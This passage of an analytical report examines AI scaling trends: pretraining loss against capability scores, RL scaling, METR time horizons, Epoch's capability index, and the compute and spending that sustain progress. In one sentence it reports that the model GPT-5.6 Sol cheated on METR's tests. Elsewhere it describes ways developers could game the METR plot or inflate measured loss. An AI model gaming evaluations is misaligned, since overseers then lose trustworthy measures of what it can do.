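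Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining.

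*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The two companies measured loss on different scales, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
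| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model, which is one of Kaplan's objections to relying on such a limit. The Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

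Over longer periods, lower loss does go with higher capability scores. Each company's lowest-loss model in the table is also its most capable. But the gain in score for a given drop in loss has varied. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. The score rose by only 27, including any gains from OpenAI's further RL in the meantime.

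Developers could also deliberately break the relation between loss and ability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers facing a limit on how low their loss may go could raise their measured loss without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

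### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. At the new rate, OpenAI would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

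The chart shows a trend in loss over time, so it doesn't test the scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Compute alone is unlikely to explain recent progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms.

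One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to help with the research. Pachocki writes that AI systems now contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks many such advances could come in quick succession as early as 2027. If AI's help caused the bend, the faster rate might continue or increase.

Another explanation is that OpenAI had neglected pretraining and is catching up. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. GPT-4.5 was the exception. A company that returns to pretraining after a gap could use several years of accumulated ideas at once, and its progress would slow again once it had used them up. Thirteen models are too few to tell this explanation from the first, and both may be partly right.

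The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but mentions a concern about tokens. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, cancelling about two years of progress at the old rate. This error would make the trend before 2026 look too flat and so exaggerate the bend. It could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the method again.

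Ord's other worry is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code overstates their general improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web text and other material. His estimates of how loss relates to ability hardly changed with the material he used. This makes the worry less serious, although he did not test OpenAI's models.

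Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison because a different company measured it. The loss on that curve fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025. From April to November 2026, counting the newest internal model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic's progress has also sped up, but by much less than sevenfold. This is consistent with something particular to OpenAI, either catching up or measurement, explaining much of the bend.

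METR also found no acceleration of similar size in ECI, 机器之心 reports. Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect a smaller one. Suppose ability had been rising by 16 points a year, 14 from RL and other later training and 2 from lower loss. If the contribution from lower loss grew sevenfold, the total would rise to 28 points a year, which is less than double. A change of that size would be hard to see in a noisy index after only a few months. Changes in how much ability a given drop in loss brings would make it smaller still.

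### Ability from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

RL can make a model more capable without making it a better predictor of text. During RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program or a person can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Many of these models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes that such reasoning does not reduce the measured loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token directly, so it does not reflect what the model could work out with more time.

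Ivanov estimated how much recent progress came without lower loss. He fitted ECI to release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model for 19 open-weight reasoning models, which had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) did not need lower loss. Ivanov doubts that this share applies directly to the leading companies' private models. The share also includes all improvements made after pretraining, not only those from RL.

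Developers can scale both the compute used for RL and the compute a model uses on each answer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by a fairly steady amount each time either was multiplied by the same factor. The compute axes had no numbers, but in 2025 Ord estimated from the spacing that a gain requiring 100 times the compute per answer would require about 10,000 times the compute in RL. If he is right, RL is an expensive way to gain ability once developers have made the first cheap increases.

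The most careful public test of RL scaling is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value, A its ceiling, C the RL compute, M the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. With a start of 30%, a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, the success rate is 45% at M, 57% at ten times M and 59.7% at a hundred times M. In pretraining, by contrast, the loss curve shows no comparable levelling-off over the range that developers have tested.

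The largest run took 100,000 hours of processor time, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. That extrapolates by a factor of two, on problems like those used in training, whereas developers have extrapolated pretraining loss by factors of hundreds. Performance levelled off at different ceilings for different RL methods, and a method that was ahead with little compute could end up behind with more. A larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling. So each ceiling applies to one RL method and one pretrained model, and developers can raise it by changing either.

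Results from using more compute on each problem go back further. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let models attempt the same problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved rose smoothly as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software faults, one model fixed 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250 attempts.

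The model evidently had almost no chance of solving many of the faults, and more attempts help little with those. If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 independent attempts, each with a 15.9% chance of success, would have solved practically all of them. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise the correct answer, such as software tests or a proof checker, and no such check exists for a business plan or a research direction.

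RL matters to the scaling premise because it could sustain progress if pretraining stalled. Larsen and colleagues think RL and related training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the arrival of large-scale RL explains why the abilities of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and those of Anthropic's models in late 2025. If so, the companies may not be able to repeat these speed-ups by the same means.

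### Scoring both routes on the five tests

| Test | From loss to ability | From RL and reasoning compute to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Range of fit | Mixed. The two move together over years, but only 18 of 46 tasks followed a simple curve. | Good for repeated attempts, over four orders of magnitude. Narrow for RL. |
| Unseen cases | Fair for familiar benchmarks and an unchanged recipe. Poor for new abilities, which nobody has placed on the loss scale in advance. | RL forecasts have worked at about twice the fitted compute. |
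| Stability | Poor. Models with equal loss differ by 22 points in ability. | Poor. The ceiling moves with the training method and the starting model. |
| Explanation | Partial. Tasks with many steps account for some of the jumps. | Partial for repeated attempts. The RL curve is a fit without a theory behind it. |
| Known limits | Poor. Nobody knows the floor, or which abilities lie just above it. | Partial. Progress is harder where no one can check the answers. |

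The link between loss and ability is much less law-like than the link between compute and loss, and loss can understate or overstate progress. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while its models improved enormously. Loss is now falling seven times faster, but ability probably won't rise seven times faster too. Measurements of ability are better evidence than loss about when AI will cross a danger threshold.

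## Measured ability over time

Debate about how fast AI systems are improving centers on two measurements: METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers plot both against models' release dates to get a yearly rate of progress.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take a skilled person about 30 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On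 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it act in many steps. The agent normally attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

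ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

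The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and need no knowledge of a particular company or codebase. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

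### How Epoch AI fits its index

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because weak models score near zero on a hard one and strong models score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI joins benchmarks together with a method that testing companies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the whole table of results. No model has to take every test, provided that enough models have taken overlapping ones.

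The formula does not determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. An ECI of 150 therefore means only that a model does about as well as GPT-5, whereas a time horizon of two hours has a meaning outside the test.

### Seven months, then four

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and twice as many long ones, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models. The table gives the doubling time on each suite.

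| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster when measured from a later starting date, which is evidence of acceleration. But roughly the same models also appear to improve faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. The new suite cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on both the models and the tasks used to measure it.

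ECI shows a similar change. The best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Reasoning models can't fully explain a speed-up that began in April 2024, five months before the first of them came out. Epoch AI's scores for non-reasoning models also show a speed-up. The best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points in the following year. Either something else was already speeding up progress, or GPT-4 had been so far ahead that other models needed a year to catch up.

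### Where the task suite runs out

The two measurements agree fairly well on the models they both cover. The horizons below come from Time Horizon 1.1, except the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Ajeya Cotra of METR gave in February 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

| Model | Release | Time horizon (95% range) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) | 126 |
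| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4 hours) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0 hours) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12 hours) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | 155 |

The ranges widen because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR (2026) warned in January that the horizon "is not precise", and Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, could not say whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

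In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), and METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In June it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on the tests. By November METR was combining several kinds of evidence to assess public models' ability to do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

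ECI has lasted longer because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, ahead of the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain of 11.5 points in five months is about twice the pace of a steady 14 points a year. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend. Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 154.0 to 153.1 between two of Epoch AI's tables.

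### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend on four measures of AI ability. The simplest was a single straight line. Others allowed a break in the line, or separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The rest curved upwards at different rates, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

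The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its error on models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when they left out a model or a short stretch of data, or selected the models differently.

Progress on three measures had clearly sped up since 2023: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast, and another to all other models. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once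 and has been steady since, whereas an upward curve implies that it will keep speeding up.

The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Companies have not directed much RL at such tasks, which may be why progress followed a single trend line. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

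The three measures that accelerated all come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best. They measure much the same abilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks. Some abilities in catastrophe arguments, such as finding flaws in software, also have answers that a computer can check. Others, such as persuading people or planning over years, do not, and the April comparison provides no evidence about them.

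Most of the eight curves also could not represent a slowdown. A broken line and the separate line for reasoning models could have turned flatter, but the researchers did not test an S-curve. That omission has mattered little so far because the ECI record has kept rising.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying its internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and a definite goal about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

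The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI, on which scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR for that gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

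METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the guess. It adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

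If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale RL sped up progress once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, then Anthropic's speedup is less ominous. A company that has done little RL can multiply its RL compute many times over within a year or two. Once RL takes up a large share of the company's total compute, RL compute can grow no faster than the total.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. The table shows how fast each company's best score to date rose, in points a year. The last column also uses Epoch AI's November 2026 reports, which put Fable 5.2 at 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same level.

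| Company | March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to July 2026 | October 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 21 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 16 | 21 |

The figures up to July 2026 fit nostalgebraist's account well. Anthropic's progress had sped up by about 60%, while the pace at OpenAI, which had adopted large-scale RL earlier, had hardly changed. By November OpenAI's progress had sped up too, which a switch to RL in 2024 cannot explain. The return to pretraining that bent OpenAI's loss curve in 2026 may explain it, as may AI's help with research. Each figure depends on two scores with errors of a few points, so the table is precise enough to show that both companies are now progressing faster, but not to identify the cause.

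### An S-curve that had already turned

Two forecasts from early 2026 erred in the same direction. In February Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve,

h = H / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, H the ceiling, k the steepness and d₀ the inflection point, after which growth slows. The best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

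An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the inflection date, were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the data that Ge and colleagues used ended just before that model. The range around the Opus 4.5 estimate was wide enough to allow that ceiling, but the ranges for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview start above it, at 5.3 and 8.5 hours.

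The fit went wrong partly because it minimised errors in minutes. A ten-minute error counts the same for every model, although it is tiny for a three-hour horizon and nearly twice GPT-4's horizon on the original suite. The last few models therefore determined almost the whole curve, and over that short stretch their horizons happened to rise in roughly equal steps. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models as much weight as late ones. METR also gives a general reason to distrust S-curves fitted before the bend. They look like exponentials at that stage, so small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

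Ge and colleagues preferred a second model, in which the horizon is a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own S-curve. γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The curve for base ability has its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning has its inflection point in June 2026. The model's forecast nearly matches METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026, then levels off.

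METR's suite ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models in May, so the horizon can't directly test the levelling-off. But progress was already ahead of both curves. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have reached about six hours by May 2026 on the original suite's figures, or nine on the newer suite's. Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours or more. ECI, which has risen along with the horizon, rose faster after June than before.

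Ge and colleagues said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. Their argument holds even though their curves failed. If progress comes from a series of techniques that each level off, it looks exponential only while new techniques keep arriving, and the record of past horizons can't guarantee that they will.

### A forecast that was too low within weeks

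On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the best model's time horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. She gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Of the 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

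Cotra's starting point was sound, and almost all of the error came from the growth rate she assumed. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 21 hours at the end of 2026, one of 131 days gives 42 hours, and one of 89 days gives 116. All three doubling times came from METR's data, and the second already gives a figure outside the range to which Cotra assigned a 60% probability. She had to choose between a long-run rate and a recent one, like the analyst of the economy with 2% long-run growth and 6% recent growth.

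Nobody will be able to score the forecast properly, because METR cannot use its suite to distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview with more than seven months of the year left, and ECI has since risen faster than before, so the original median was very probably too low. The revised guess may be right, but no measurement supports it directly. Cotra added that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that would rule out full automation of AI research within the year. She put the chance of such automation at about 10%.

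### Whether the scale measures anything

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed on them were a small, biased sample. If those people were slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, if the longest tasks take half as long as METR believes, the latest doubling disappears.

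*How to game the METR plot* raises the separate concern that a company could increase its models' horizons by training on problems similar to those in HCAST, one of the suite's three sets of tasks, because a model's accuracy on HCAST is enough to reproduce the trend. Such training is unlikely to explain much of the growth, since the trend agrees with ECI. However, ECI also leans towards mathematics and code, so a company could train for both measures.

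Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. They estimated the shape of the relation from the data. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted success on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's own method did on all 12 measures they used.

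The correction mostly affects models of GPT-4's generation, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, they got almost exactly METR's published curve. They mainly warn about extending the curve. Tasks of a week or a month may not lie on the same line, since the relation could turn flat or steep again beyond the tasks METR has tested.

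Cotra gives a reason to expect trouble there. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide longer projects into tasks of that size, they might make progress on projects of any length, and their time horizon would rise sharply without the agents becoming much more able. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

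A deeper objection is that ability has no natural unit. For the same models, the time horizon has grown exponentially while ECI has risen linearly, perhaps with one change of slope. In the table of five models, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of three or four ECI points. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more hours to the horizon than all earlier progress combined, but less than a fifth as many doublings as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. No experiment can decide which description is right, because "twice as able" has no agreed meaning. Whether AI is improving exponentially or linearly therefore depends on whether ability is measured in hours of human work or in points on an index.

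The objection also weakens the evidence for acceleration. Most of ECI's harder benchmarks appeared after 2023 and test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which companies were training for. If these tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older tests did, and the fitted formula does not fully correct for this, steady progress would appear to speed up once models reached their level of difficulty.

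Some comparisons avoid the problem because they do not depend on how the scale is stretched, such as how long two companies take to cover the same range. OpenAI took 259 days to go from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) on ECI, and Anthropic took 197 days to go from 150.0 (Opus 4.5) to 162.5 (Fable 5). Anthropic advanced further in about three-quarters of the time on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, though OpenAI had already shown that such progress was possible.

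The date when a model crosses a fixed level does not depend on the unit either. If the danger threshold is the ability to break into a particular kind of network unaided, testing for that ability will give the same date whether the unit shows ability rising linearly or exponentially. The scale matters when someone extends the line to predict the date. No one making a catastrophe argument has yet placed the threshold precisely on either scale. Lifland makes the most definite attempt by requiring tasks that take a person ten years, which is more than a thousand times the longest horizon that METR can reliably measure.

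### How law-like the trend over time is

| Test | Result for ability over calendar time |
|---|---|
| Range of fit | Fair. Horizons have grown from seconds to about 16 hours since 2019, but a single line does not fit the whole period. |
| Unseen cases | Right about the direction, poor on the rate. Long-run trends forecast too little progress in 2026, and an S-curve failed within months. |
| Stability | Poor. ECI's slope more than doubled with reasoning models, and it differs between companies and kinds of task. |
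| Explanation | Weak. Reasoning models, RL and AI's help with research are plausible causes, but no theory gives the rate. |
| Known limits | Good for the measurement, since METR says where its suite stops working. Poor for the trend itself. |

Ability over time is a trend in Popper's sense, and it is less stable than the relation between compute and loss. Recent progress has mostly been faster than the long-run trend predicted, but it could also slow without warning. This instability matters most for the version of the scaling premise that specifies dates, because METR's three doubling times give time horizons for the end of 2026 that differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing among them requires evidence about what has been driving progress and how long developers can keep supplying it.

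## The inputs that keep the trend going

A scaling law has no time variable, so it produces a trend over time only while developers keep raising compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by 25% a year if compute grows fivefold each year, and by 7% a year if compute grows by half each year. The law is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from how much money, electricity and equipment people supply.

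### What makes training compute grow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Two other figures on the dashboard roughly account for this growth. The cost of a training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computation every year. Together, these increases would multiply training compute by about 5.2 a year (3.5 × 1.49).

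The cost figure includes the effect of longer runs. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, notes that such estimates spread the price of the hardware over its use, so a run that occupies the same chips for twice as long counts as twice as expensive. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 a year for growth in the value of the chips in use at any one time.

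| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More money's worth of chips in use at once | 2.5 | 56% |
| More computation per dollar of chips | 1.49 | 24% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| Together | 5.2 | 100% |

More than half of the growth comes from buying more chips, though the split is approximate because the figures cover slightly different years. Chips have also improved less steadily than a yearly average suggests. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

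Runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who starts a long run commits to the methods and chips of the starting date, while a rival who waits can start with better ones. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and that the run has to finish on a given date. A run of length t then delivers an amount of effective compute proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. That makes g equal to ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. On the current trend runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Quicker progress in algorithms would lower the limit. If algorithms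 improved tenfold a year, the best length would be under five months.

The public record of training compute has also become thin. The largest known run in an Epoch AI summary is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold since GPT-4, only a doubling each year. For most of the Claude models released in 2026, the only public figure is the upper limit that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed, 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. The fivefold rate therefore describes the years up to 2025 better than 2026, when ability rose faster than before.

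Companies' total compute use, including experiments and serving customers as well as training, is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company's total compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

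### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world product and 3% of the United States' GDP. If AI spending is a share s of the economy and multiplies by g each year while the economy multiplies by e, it will reach a larger share S after

t = ln(S/s) / ln(g/e)

years. The table starts from 1% and assumes that world product grows by 5% a year in money terms. For comparison, the world invests about a quarter of its product in everything, including houses, roads and factories.

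| Yearly growth of AI capital spending | Years to 10% of world product | Years to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold, the recent rate at the largest cloud companies | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 2.7-fold, enough for fourfold growth in compute bought at current rates of chip improvement | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Spending could keep outgrowing the economy at its recent rate until about 2030 and still be less than a tenth of it. It could not continue this way for much of the following decade unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion, calling the current growth of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon."

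The leading developers can postpone this for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

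Spending might stop growing sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the large cloud companies' investment rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. Analysts then expect it to stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If budgets were flat, the compute bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, which has recently been about 50% a year. But analysts' forecasts have been unreliable even for the current year. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

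A plateau in spending would not stop progress immediately. Companies would still add chips to those they already own, each new generation would be better, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029.

### Capital and revenue

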